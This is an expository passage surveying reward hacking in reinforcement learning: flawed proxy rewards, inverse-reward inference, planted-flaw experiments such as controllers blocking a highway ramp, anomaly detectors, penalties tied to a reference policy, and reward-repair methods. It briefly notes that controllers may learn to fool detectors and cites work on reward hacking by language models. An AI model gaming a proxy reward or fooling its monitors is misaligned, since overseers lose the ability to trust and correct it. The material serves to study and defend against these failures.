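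A bonus that only resembles this form can change which behaviour is optimal. In lecture slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a short path to a goal worth 100 points, where each step loses 1 point. If every step towards the goal earns an extra 3 points, a step forward and a step back together earn 1 point, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Deducting 3 points for every step back makes the bonus potential-based, and the round trip again loses 2 points. Randløv and Alstrøm made the same mistake in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles around its starting point.

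Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Apart from rescaling, any other change to the reward may alter the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment. If the environment is fixed and known, many more rewards give the same optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all of them. Each state s can be assigned any number Ψ(s). For an optimal action, the reward plus the discounted Ψ of the next state must equal Ψ(s) in expectation. For any other action, this sum must be smaller, by any amount. An optimal policy therefore shows which action is best but not whether the alternatives are slightly worse or disastrous.

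A policy that chooses at random can reveal more, provided that its probabilities follow a known rule. Under one common rule, an action's probability rises exponentially with its advantage, so the frequency of each mistake shows how costly the mistake is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a similar case, an agent that maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of their randomness. They show that a policy π is optimal for the reward

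$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

for any function v whatever. Here T gives the probability of each next state, and v(s) turns out to be the total the agent can expect from state s onwards. With 1,000 states and six bitrates, the reward has 6,000 unknown values. The policy supplies 5,000 independent numbers, because the six probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves 1,000 values free, one per state.

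An algorithm has to fill this gap with an assumption. Cao and colleagues observe that many methods in effect take v to be constant, which treats the agent as if it maximised only immediate reward. For the Pensieve controller that fills its buffer at the lowest bitrate before jumping to high definition, these methods would wrongly infer a preference for low-quality video at the start.

Pensieve outputs probabilities, but they are imperfect evidence of the reward because their final values also reflect the training schedule. Mao and colleagues added an entropy bonus to keep the controller exploring, and lowered the bonus's weight from 1 to 0.1 during training.

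### Observing the controller in several environments

Choices in other conditions narrow the set of possible rewards. The streaming controller stayed at an expected stall of 0.2 seconds, which puts its stall weight above 5. If it moves up when the expected stall is 0.16 seconds, the weight is also below 6.25. Amin and Singh describe the general case, in which each observed policy gives a set of linear inequalities on the reward and each new environment adds more. They proved that an experimenter who can impose any dynamics on a fixed set of states needs a small, logarithmic number of environments to recover the reward up to scale and a constant. An experimenter with a limited set of environments can do nearly as well as the best possible selection by picking the most informative one at each step.

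More data may reveal nothing new about the objective if it comes from the wrong environment. On a steady 10 Mbps link, no choice of bitrate causes a stall once playback has begun, so the controller would behave identically with a stall weight of 0.5, 4.3 or 100. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this result for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If all possible behaviours in one environment are the same in some respect, but those in another environment differ in it, even unlimited feedback from the first cannot rule out some rewards that feedback from the second would. Their example has two small grids of white and grey cells with different layouts. Every reward that fits optimal behaviour in one grid also fits optimal behaviour in the other, but some rewards that fit the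 second grid do not fit the first.

Larian and colleagues also tested a method that chooses informative environments before choosing examples within them. They generated 50 grids with the same underlying reward and held back ten for testing. With demonstrations as the feedback, their method used 4.3 grids on average, and the inferred reward led to optimal behaviour on the held-back grids. Picking the same number of examples at random used slightly more grids, 5.2, but did substantially worse. Which environments were used evidently mattered more than how many. An auditor cannot copy the method directly, because it relies on a teacher who already knows the true reward, but the same lesson applies to streaming, where the sessions worth examining are those in which a stall is a real possibility.

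Cao and colleagues proved that observing two agents with the same reward is enough to determine that reward up to a constant, provided that the agents' discount factors or their environments' dynamics differ enough, in a sense the paper defines. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for this when the agents differ only in their discount factors. Both results assume that the observer knows each policy exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations may be ill-conditioned, in which case small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the reward.

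The theorem also assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. The streaming reward also depends on what happens next, because it penalises any stall that a download causes. With rewards of this type, a shaping bonus cannot be detected from behaviour in any environment that has the same discount factor.

Such rewards also transfer badly. Suppose a request causes a stall half the time, and the true reward is −2 for a stall and 0 otherwise. A reward of 0 for a stall and −2 otherwise has the same average, −1, so it produces the same policy. On a better network, where the request causes a stall one time in ten, the averages are −0.2 and −1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward inferred in one environment can imply any average reward for actions whose consequences differ in another. Assuming a formula with a few unknown weights, as in the bitrate example, removes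 most of this ambiguity, but the conclusion then depends on the formula being correct.

### Poor training or a different reward

Everything above assumes a known link between the reward and the policy, such as perfect optimisation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward combined with a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy. For any policy and any reward, at least one planner connects the two. For example, a planner can ignore its reward and always produce the observed policy. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help much. One very simple explanation combines a planner that maximises immediate reward with a reward that gives one point for whatever the agent does. Another combines a planner that minimises immediate reward with the negative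 of that reward. Observing the agent in more environments does not identify the reward either.

Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about people, whose planning nobody can inspect. Engineers know far more about a trained controller. They chose the training algorithm, usually have the reward formula, and can run the controller in any situation they can simulate. But they often don't know how far the controller is from optimal.

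If that shortfall is limited, a weaker form of the inference still holds. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) turns each demonstrator's declared level of suboptimality into a linear constraint on the reward and keeps the rewards that satisfy all the constraints. For the bitrate choice, if the controller's score is within ε of the best available, staying implies only that μ is at least 5(1 − ε). A shortfall of 0.14 is enough to make staying consistent with Pensieve's weight of 4.3. One of the paper's guarantees requires only that the demonstrators together cover enough situations, even if none of them is near-optimal. But someone still has to declare the levels of suboptimality, and a wrong declaration could exclude the true reward.

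Researchers can check an inference method on a system whose reward they know. *IR³* (2026), which uses inverse reinforcement learning to look for reward hacking in language models, compares its reconstructed rewards with five known reward models.

An auditor who has the reward formula and a small enough environment can avoid the inference by computing the optimal policy and comparing it with the learned one. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a browser tool for teaching reinforcement learning, shows why the comparison matters. An agent starts in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid and should reach the opposite corner, where it receives a reward of 10. Each earlier step gives a reward of −0.1. Two cells are pits, which end the episode and normally give a reward of −10.

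Jueng changed the pit reward to +5 and trained the agent with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each cell by trial and error. The learned policy went to a pit in all ten runs, each with a different random seed. The same happened in all ten runs with a pit reward of +20.

The two cases look identical, but the optimal policies differ. Jueng computed them by value iteration, which starts with a guess for the value of every cell and repeatedly recalculates each value from the best available move until the values stop changing. The nearest pit is four steps from the start, and the goal is eight steps away. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a pit reward of P, the route to the pit is worth 0.857P − 0.285, and the route to the goal is worth 6.38.

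| Pit reward | Value of pit route | Value of goal route | Optimal policy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Goal | Pit, 10 of 10 seeds |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Pit | Pit, 10 of 10 seeds |

The routes are equally good at a pit reward of 7.774. Above that threshold, falling into the pit is optimal, so an agent that does so has learned to maximise the reward as written. Below it, an agent that goes to the pit has failed to maximise that reward. Jueng at first mistook the +5 case for reward hacking.

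Jueng attributes the failure at +5 to poor exploration. The pit is closer than the goal and ends the episode, and every training episode ended in a pit, so the agent could not learn what the goal was worth. This explanation is convincing, but Jueng did not test it by rerunning the +5 case with more exploration. The computed optimum shows that training fell short, whatever the cause.

Retraining with a corrected reward would not have distinguished the two cases. With the pit back at −10, the same algorithm learns to reach the goal, so the correction removes the behaviour whether or not the faulty reward had made it optimal. The difference matters for the repair because better exploration would probably also work at +5, but at +20 it would only help the agent find the pit more reliably.

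Value iteration is impractical for a controller like Pensieve, whose inputs vary continuously, but an auditor can still check single decisions. One of the algorithms that Mao and colleagues compared with Pensieve tries every sequence of bitrates for the next five pieces. With six bitrates there are 7,776 sequences, and the search took at most 27 milliseconds. If some sequence clearly beats the controller's choice on the written reward, that reward probably does not explain the choice. The check depends on an accurate forecast of download speeds, and it ignores anything beyond the fifth piece.

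### Behaviour measures

Pit-seeking is easy to recognise. A complaint that a streaming controller "takes too many risks" is harder to investigate until someone says what would count as more or less of it. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, propose to define a behaviour by a behaviour measure, which is any function m that assigns a number to a policy:

$$m:\Pi\to\mathbb{R}$$

Π is the set of policies, and a larger number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. Expected return is one such function. For behaviours that an operator wants explained, Rachum and colleagues favour measures based on the policy's action probabilities over a fixed set of observations. Their measure of tailgating is the average probability that the policy does not slow down, taken over observations in which the car ahead is close. A measure of risk-taking for streaming could be the average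 probability of requesting a higher bitrate over a few hundred recorded moments with a nearly empty buffer. Other measures are differences, such as the probability of overtaking minus the probability of staying in lane in the same situation.

Such a measure requires no new simulation and can be differentiated with respect to the neural network's parameters. The gradient shows which way the parameters would have to move to strengthen the behaviour. Comparing it with the update from each training record would show which records strengthened or weakened the behaviour in a given round of training. The gradient can also guide a search for the smallest policy change that brings the measure to a chosen level, which would show where the policy has to act differently.

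These answers concern how a behaviour arose and what would change it, but they do not show that the reward made it optimal. In the grid, the records that strengthened pit-seeking would presumably be visits to the pit at both +5 and +20. The attribution method also covers only one round at a time, so it misses cases where an early update changed the experience the agent later collected.

Rachum and colleagues analyse how three existing explanation methods could be adapted to behaviour measures, but implement none of the adaptations. They do demonstrate a measurement in HighJax, their version of a motorway simulator. The reward deducts 1 for a collision and adds up to 0.4 per step for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right. During training, the agent first learned to survive by slowing down and staying right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85. It then learned to speed up, and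 collisions became more frequent. They explain that the extra speed earned more reward than the collisions took away. The weights make this plausible, since two and a half steps at the maximum speed reward offset one collision penalty, not counting the reward a car misses after crashing. They present this explanation as a simplified analysis and did not retrain the agent with a heavier penalty.

To measure the collision behaviour, they picked six observations in which the agent had turned left, turned right or accelerated and had crashed two steps later. They averaged the probabilities of those actions and plotted the average over the course of training. Six hand-picked observations are a narrow basis for a measure, and the paper discusses how difficult it is to choose them well. If the observations for an overtaking measure all show a car 20 metres ahead, a policy that overtakes at 10 metres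 will score misleadingly low. A policy may also act senselessly in situations it never reaches, so a high score on observations borrowed from another policy does not necessarily mean that the behaviour ever occurs.

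## Controlled experiments in which the true goal is measured

It is hard to infer a controller's objective from its behaviour with confidence, so some experimenters specify the objective themselves. They write two reward formulas for a simulated task, a true reward and a proxy with a deliberate flaw. They train a controller on the proxy alone, then score its behaviour on both. If the true score falls as the proxy score rises, the flaw is probably the cause.

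Pan and colleagues did this in 2022 with four simulators and nine flawed proxies, and later researchers have reused three of those simulators.

### Nine planted flaws

In the traffic simulator, the controller sets the acceleration of a few automated cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID simulator, it receives daily test results for a population modelled on Austin, Texas, and can raise, lower or keep the level of social distancing, which has five stages. In the glucose simulator, it sets the insulin dose for a patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

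| Simulator | True goal | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Acceleration penalty too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Lane-change penalty too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Mean speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Speed counted only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Balance of health, economy and politics | Health cost too small | No | No |
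| COVID | Same | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | Too little weight on smoothness | No | No |
| Riverraid | Same | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Glucose | Low cost of treatment | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues tested whether a flawed proxy reward does more damage when the controller is a better optimiser. In their main test, they trained neural networks of different sizes on the same proxy. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulator. Larger networks often earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

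A larger network is not always a better optimiser, so they also varied three other things, each in one simulator. In Riverraid, where the proxy put too little weight on smoothness, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one, which is the pattern Karwowski and colleagues explained geometrically. The paper's summary still lists that proxy as harmless, presumably because it is based on network size, so the count of five harmful flaws out of nine depends on how the controller is made more capable. In the traffic simulator, they let the controller choose its accelerations more finely, and in the COVID simulator they tested more of the population, which gave the controller better information. Both changes lowered the true reward, though only slightly in the COVID simulator. The proxy reward stayed roughly level, so an operator who watched only the proxy would not have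 noticed the decline.

### The highway merge

The clearest of the nine cases takes place on a highway where cars from an on-ramp have to merge into traffic. Most of the cars are controlled by a standard model of human driving, in which each car goes as fast as it can but slows down when it gets too close to the car ahead. The learned policy sets the acceleration of each automated car based on the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind. The proxy rewards the mean speed of the traffic instead of short commutes, though the two goals seem much the same.

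Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars on the main road. Larger networks learned to stop the automated cars on the ramp and keep them there. With no cars merging, traffic on the main road moved faster, and the mean speed rose because the main road carried far more cars than the ramp. But the average commute became much longer because the cars on the ramp stayed stopped.

The two measures can diverge, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 cars, two of them on the ramp, have one kilometre to travel in a five-minute simulation.

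| Policy | 18 cars on the main road | 2 cars on the ramp | Mean speed | Mean travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 20 m/s, 50 s | 20 m/s, 50 s | 20 m/s | 50 s |
| Block the ramp | 25 m/s, 40 s | 0 m/s, 300 s | 22.5 m/s | 66 s |

When one of 20 cars stops from 20 m/s, their mean speed falls by only 1 m/s, however long the car stays stopped. The travel time it adds keeps growing until the simulation ends. A policy can therefore make up for a few permanently stuck cars in mean speed, but not in mean travel time. Blocking earns more proxy reward than merging, so poor training can't explain why the larger networks learned to block.

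### Sudden drops in the true reward

In four of the five harmful cases, as the networks grew, the true reward dropped sharply at some size while the proxy reward jumped. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions, and the behaviour usually changed qualitatively at the same point. The merge task suggests why, since a car either joins the highway or stays on the ramp, with little in between for a slightly larger network to learn. An engineer who tested larger and larger networks and saw the true reward hold steady would have had little warning of the drop.

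A drop in true reward is evidence of a worse policy only to the extent that the true reward measures the right things. In the COVID simulator, when the proxy omitted political cost, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This looks like the better policy for health and the economy. Its true reward was lower because Pan and colleagues counted the political cost of imposing restrictions while few people were visibly ill, and a public health official might well disagree with that choice.

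The glucose case, where the decline was gradual, is more awkward still because the simulator does not determine which formula is the true goal. The proxy measured the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a patient short of money. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, so treatment cost more overall at $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues later reversed the roles in *Correlated Proxies*, using the same simulator with health as the true goal and the cost of insulin as the proxy.

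Checking that the proxy and true rewards correlate would not have given much protection either. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation over 30 runs of a controller, both very early in training and when its proxy reward was highest. It was lower at the second point but usually still high, even where reward hacking occurred. It was negative only in the merging task that used mean speed as the proxy. Yet Laidlaw and colleagues found that higher speeds went with shorter commutes in moments sampled from human-like driving in the traffic simulator, so mean speed is a reasonable proxy until a controller learns to stop its cars on the ramp.

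### Comparing an unknown policy with a trusted one

Operators often can't measure the true reward once a controller is running, so Pan and colleagues proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. A detector receives one trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not necessarily excellent. It must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic without access to the true reward.

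To build the task, the researchers trained policies of many sizes on four flawed traffic proxies and one flawed COVID proxy, and averaged each policy's true reward over 5 to 32 runs. One researcher labelled each policy by comparing its true reward with that of the other policies, and the team discarded ambiguous cases. This left 74 policies, 38 of them problematic. In each task, they chose a small or medium-sized network as the trusted policy, because smaller networks had earned reasonable true reward without reward hacking.

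Their detectors run the unknown policy in the simulator. At regular intervals (every step for COVID, every tenth step for traffic), a detector takes the state that the unknown policy has reached and obtains two sets of action probabilities, P from the unknown policy and Q from the trusted one. It then measures how far apart they are. One measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q),$$

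where KL(P‖M) is the average of log(P/M) over actions drawn from P. The other is the Hellinger distance, here half the sum of (√P − √Q)² over the actions. Both are zero when the policies agree. Suppose that on some day the trusted COVID policy would raise restrictions with probability 0.1, keep them with 0.3 and lower them with 0.6, while the unknown policy has 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then about 0.20 and the Hellinger distance about 0.21. Finally, the detector turns the distances from a whole run into one anomaly score, either their mean or their range.

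The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random problematic policy higher than a random acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weight | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed counted too narrowly | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
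| Merge, mean speed for commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weight | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector did little better than guessing on at least one task. The two mean distances nearly failed on the ramp-blocking case, even though anyone watching the cars would have seen the problem. The scores are also coarse, because seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones give only 21 pairs to rank. The gap between 81.0% and 76.2% in the first row comes from a single pair.

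Pan and colleagues also report each detector's F1 score at the alarm threshold that gives the best result. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of problematic policies caught). In the first task, all three detectors reach 0.824. Flagging all ten policies gives the same score, because seven are problematic.

The COVID row suggests one reason for the failures, though Pan and colleagues did not test it. The problematic policies there may differ from the trusted one mainly in when they tighten restrictions. If they agree with it on most days, the mean distance stays small even though the range is large. A more basic problem is that a policy much better than the trusted one also differs from it, so distance alone cannot show whether a policy is worse. Pan and colleagues also warn that a controller trained to satisfy a detector may learn to fool it.

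### Why a trusted policy is hard to obtain

Choosing a small network worked in the benchmark because the experimenters had already measured the true reward and knew that small networks behaved acceptably. An operator without that measurement would not know what counts as small, because the size of the trusted network varied even between versions of the merge task. It had one hidden layer of four units in the version that rewarded mean speed, and two layers of 96 units in the version with a wrong reward weight.

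Verifying the trusted policy is also a problem, because people can check it in the situations it normally gets into, but the detector relies on its choices in situations that the unknown policy has reached. For example, if a careful driving policy has never been stuck on a ramp beside moving traffic, nobody has checked what it does there.

An operator could use an existing controller or records of human behaviour instead. Both are familiar, but if either is poor, a real improvement on it will look like an anomaly. For a new kind of task, there may be no existing controller or records to use.

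Some outside information is unavoidable, though. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies language models trained with automatic checkers, proves this for deterministic monitors that see only the training record, including the checker's rewards. The same record can arise whether the rewarded answers are right or wrong, so no such monitor can guarantee correct detection in both cases.

### Training close to a reference policy

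A reference policy can also be used during training to prevent reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty from the proxy reward when the new policy departs from a base policy. They derived this approach from their lower bound on the true improvement. They compared penalizing differences in action probabilities with penalizing differences in the situations the policies reach.

The glucose simulator shows why the choice of penalty matters. A policy trained to save money on insulin gives slightly less at each step than the base policy would, so the action probabilities remain close and a penalty on actions is small. But the shortfall accumulates and moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The base policy rarely leads there, so a penalty on situations visited is large.

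That penalty is harder to compute because nobody can list how often a policy visits every possible glucose history. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. When it can do so easily, the policies are far apart. They estimated the penalty from the discriminator's output, and alternated between training the discriminator and training the policy.

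The experiments used three of the simulators from 2022, a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes, and a chatbot trained on a learned model of human preferences. In the tomato grid, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered to it. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The penalties use the χ² distance.

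| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions visited | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as penalty on actions | Not run |

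Training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in all five tasks, and far worse in traffic and glucose. Penalising differences from the base policy in the states and actions visited prevented this drop in every task where it was tried. In glucose and traffic, it also recovered about 85% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the COVID simulator it recovered only 11% of that gap, and the best variant recovered about 21%.

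The advantage over a penalty on actions is large for glucose, where the action penalty achieved nothing, but modest for traffic. Comparing only states, not the actions taken in them, gave −2.18 in traffic, hardly better than the base policy. In the tomato grid, the penalised policy beat the one trained on the true reward, so training on the true reward had not found the best policy.

The last column is good evidence that the proxy caused the failure. Switching from the proxy to the true reward raised the traffic score from −57.38 to −0.93, so the simulator and training method could produce good driving.

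However, the table reports each penalty at the strength that produced the best true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that an operator can't choose the strength this way if the true reward is unknown during training. Laidlaw and colleagues had already partly addressed this problem, finding that penalties on situations visited worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions.

Liu and colleagues also reran the method and found that its policies still entered some situations that the reference policy never visits, even though the penalty should have strongly discouraged this. They traced the problem to the discriminator, which received too few updates to track the changing policy. When they trained the discriminator more thoroughly, the policies spent much less time in those situations and did better in the worst case. They detected no such visits in the COVID and glucose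 simulators, but they caution that the discriminator may have missed rare ones.

### Doing without a good reference policy

Other control-task studies from 2025 and 2026 replace the trusted policy with another source of information about the goal. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill train a policy on the proxy, then collect preferences between its runs and those of a reference policy. Their method uses these preferences to learn a correction to the proxy, mainly by lowering the reward for behaviour in the runs judged worse, and repeats the process with the corrected proxy.

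The method outperformed training with the penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues in the traffic, COVID, glucose and tomato tasks. The reference policy only has to provide a useful contrast, and the method still matched or beat its competitors when the reference was an untrained network acting at random. This removes much of the difficulty of finding a trusted policy, but only if someone can reliably judge which of two runs is better. In the experiments, a program made these judgments using the true reward, with some random error.

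Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested the repaired rewards by training new policies on them from different random starting points, and the improvement persisted. This is stronger evidence than a detector flagging a problem, because it shows that changing the reward fixes the behaviour. With much longer training, the traffic and COVID policies maintained their performance or improved. The glucose policy eventually got worse, so its repaired reward evidently still had a flaw that enough optimisation could exploit.

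Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, screen the controller's experiences one at a time, without needing a reference policy. When a reward differs noticeably from a learned model's prediction, the algorithm briefly trains two copies of the controller, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both by the controller's current estimate of return and discards the experience if learning from it lowers the score.

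The experiments used four small grids and three simulated robots with planted bonuses. One robot arm, for example, earned a one-time bonus of 50 for holding its tip in a small hidden region for 15 consecutive frames. Policies from ordinary training exploited the bonuses, while policies from screened training did about as well as those trained on the true reward.

The screening requires initial experiences free of hacking. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely trigger the bonuses. For the grids, Opryshko and colleagues used a version of each environment with the exploit removed, which someone can build only after finding the exploit. The method also seems better suited to rare bonuses than to wrong weights. If a streaming reward penalises every stall too lightly, the initial data contain the same error, and a model trained on them will predict the light penalty as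 normal.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) shows how much detectors benefit from access to the true reward. The paper tests a combination of six detectors on 2,156 training episodes from games, simulated robots and other tasks. Three experts had judged that 21.3% of these episodes involved hacking. The combined detector reached a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%, so it would catch about 375 of the 459 hacking episodes and raise about 100 false alarms.

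Two of the six detectors take the true reward as an input. One checks the ratio of proxy to true reward, and the other looks for a fall in their correlation. Removing either lowered the F1 score from 0.80 to about 0.76, while removing any of the others lowered it by at most 0.013. Shihab and colleagues attribute this to the two detectors targeting the most common kinds of hacking. But an operator who could give a detector the true reward could probably have trained on it instead. The best general-purpose anomaly detector in the study, which learns what normal episodes look like, had an F1 score of 0.70.

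Pan and colleagues' framing has also spread beyond control tasks. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) treats reward hacking by programs that write code as an anomaly to find within a group of attempts. It compares attempts with the rest of the group, so no trusted policy is necessary, but the share of honest attempts becomes a variable to study.

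### Flaws nobody planted

Planting an error in a reward formula lets experimenters show that the error can cause a particular failure and compare remedies fairly, but it doesn't show how common such errors are. Pan and colleagues chose their nine proxies, and three of the 15 environments in the study by Shihab and colleagues were designed to provoke hacking, so neither five in nine nor 21.3% estimates the rate in working controllers.

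Unplanned exploits appeared even in these experiments. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues trained agents with a proxy that rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some of the agents found a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the game clock keeps running, so the plane survives without moving or shooting. In their summary, Pan and colleagues class both Riverraid proxies as harmless.

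Researchers can still easily catch a flaw they didn't plant if they have a reliable measure of success. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a model that interprets images and text assessed whether a simulated robot had fitted a nut. The model often signaled success too early, although nobody had built this error into it. The predicted reward rose during training, but the simulator's record of success showed that the robot never completed the task.

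The measure of success may itself be exploitable. In their chatbot experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large preference model as the true reward and a small one as the proxy. They did not train a chatbot on the large model for comparison because they had found that it too could be exploited with enough optimisation.

Flaws that nobody thought to measure are the hardest to study this way. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk and removed the penalty on twisting its waist, because the settings came from a robot that turns at the hips. On rough ground, the waist then stayed twisted at its 45° limit at every step. The robot fell in 2.8% of cases, compared with 5.3% after Bora corrected the reward, and every statistic in the training log looked better with the fault. A designer who had thought to include the waist in a true reward would have put it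 in the proxy as well. This is one robot and one continuous line of training, but the difficulty applies to any experiment with planted flaws, because someone has to think of a flaw before planting it.

Bora also found an error in a test of the finished behaviour. The test pushed many simulated robots at once and counted the falls. When the push came from one side, 88% fell at 0.5 m/s but only 50% at 2.0 m/s. All the robots had started together, so every push arrived at the same point in the stride, and adding more robots would not have fixed the error. After Bora randomised the timing, falls among walking robots rose steadily with the strength of the push, from 3% at 0.5 m/s to 47% at 2.0 m/s.

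## Reading policy graphs: a radio scheduler and its fairness reward

A radio scheduler's faults are harder to see than the twisted waist of Bora's robot, because the scheduler may make a thousand decisions a second, each a list of users or frequencies. A policy graph condenses a long record of these decisions into a diagram. Typically, each node is an action, each arrow shows that one action followed another, and labels show how often each action was taken and the average reward it earned. An analyst can then look for oddities, such as a common action that earns less than a rare one.

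Researchers at the IMDEA Networks Institute in Madrid, partly with colleagues at Northeastern University in Boston, have built three tools of this kind: EXPLORA in 2023, SymbXRL in 2025 and SIA in 2026. Jabbari and colleagues used SIA to study an antenna scheduler and attributed its odd choices to the fairness half of its reward. The fairness term does have the weakness they found, but there is little evidence that it caused the odd choices, and some evidence that it did not.

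### EXPLORA: actions and what follows them

*EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) studies a controller that divides a base station's 50 blocks of spectrum among three services: broadband, messages between machines, and traffic that needs low delay. For each service, it also picks one of three rules for sharing the spectrum among users. If every service gets at least one block, there are 31,752 possible actions.

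Feature attribution worked badly on this controller. One neural network compresses 90 measurements into nine numbers, and a second uses them to choose the action. SHAP could score only the nine numbers, which have no plain meaning, and it took 26 hours on the larger experiments. Decision trees trained to predict the controller's action from the same nine numbers were right 19% to 59% of the time.

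EXPLORA instead records the bitrates, packet counts and buffer sizes that followed each action, storing them in a graph with one node for each distinct action. In one recorded sequence, the controller gave the services 36, 3 and 11 blocks, kept that split while changing the sharing rules, then went back to its first action. The graph of this sequence has two nodes and an arrow in each direction. Comparing the measurements at the two nodes shows that broadband users got a higher bitrate after the switch back.

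The program then sorts all transitions by whether the controller changed the split, the rules, both or neither. In a version of the controller weighted towards low delay, changing only the split usually reduced the data waiting to be sent. Building the graph and extracting such summaries took 2.3 seconds on average.

The reward in this study was a weighted sum of one measurement per service: bitrate for broadband, number of packets sent for machine messages, and buffer size, with a negative weight, for the low-delay service. Fiandrino and colleagues describe buffer size as a proxy for delay, but the same buffer size can mean quite different delays. A backlog of 1,000 bytes clears in 8 milliseconds at 1 Mbps but takes 80 milliseconds at 100 kbps, and the reward penalises both equally. Pan and colleagues would call this an ontological error if the difference mattered.

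One result suggests there may be a further gap between this reward and its purpose. EXPLORA can override the controller by substituting another action from the graph. For the low-delay version, Fiandrino and colleagues tried a rule that deliberately chose actions with a lower average reward. The rule substantially reduced the low-delay service's largest buffers and barely changed bitrates. If higher-reward actions were better for that service, choosing lower-reward ones should have made its buffers larger.

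The other two services may still have dominated the total, or the average buffer size in the reward may have hidden the rare large buffers. A sign difference between the published formula and the program would also produce this result. Fiandrino and colleagues expected the rule to favour the low-delay service, but they don't explain why it should, and they report no retraining that would show which explanation is right.

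### SymbXRL: reweighting towards low delay

The obvious way to fix an underweighted reward term is to increase its weight. *SYMBXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the same slicing controller, one with a reward weighted towards broadband and the other towards the low-delay service.

The SymbXRL tool replaces raw numbers with symbols. It describes each measurement by its direction of change (up, down or steady) and the quarter of its recorded range in which it lies. For example, "steady, lowest quarter" might describe a buffer that stays nearly empty. Grouping actions in a similar way cuts the number of possible nodes for the slicing controller from 31,752 to 180.

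Both versions kept the low-delay buffer small most of the time, and the version weighted towards low delay did so only slightly more often. The broadband version held broadband's spectrum steady at a high level about 93% of the time, while the low-delay version varied its allocations much more, though this did little for the low-delay service. Duttagupta and colleagues conclude that adjusting the weights is not enough to tune the controller.

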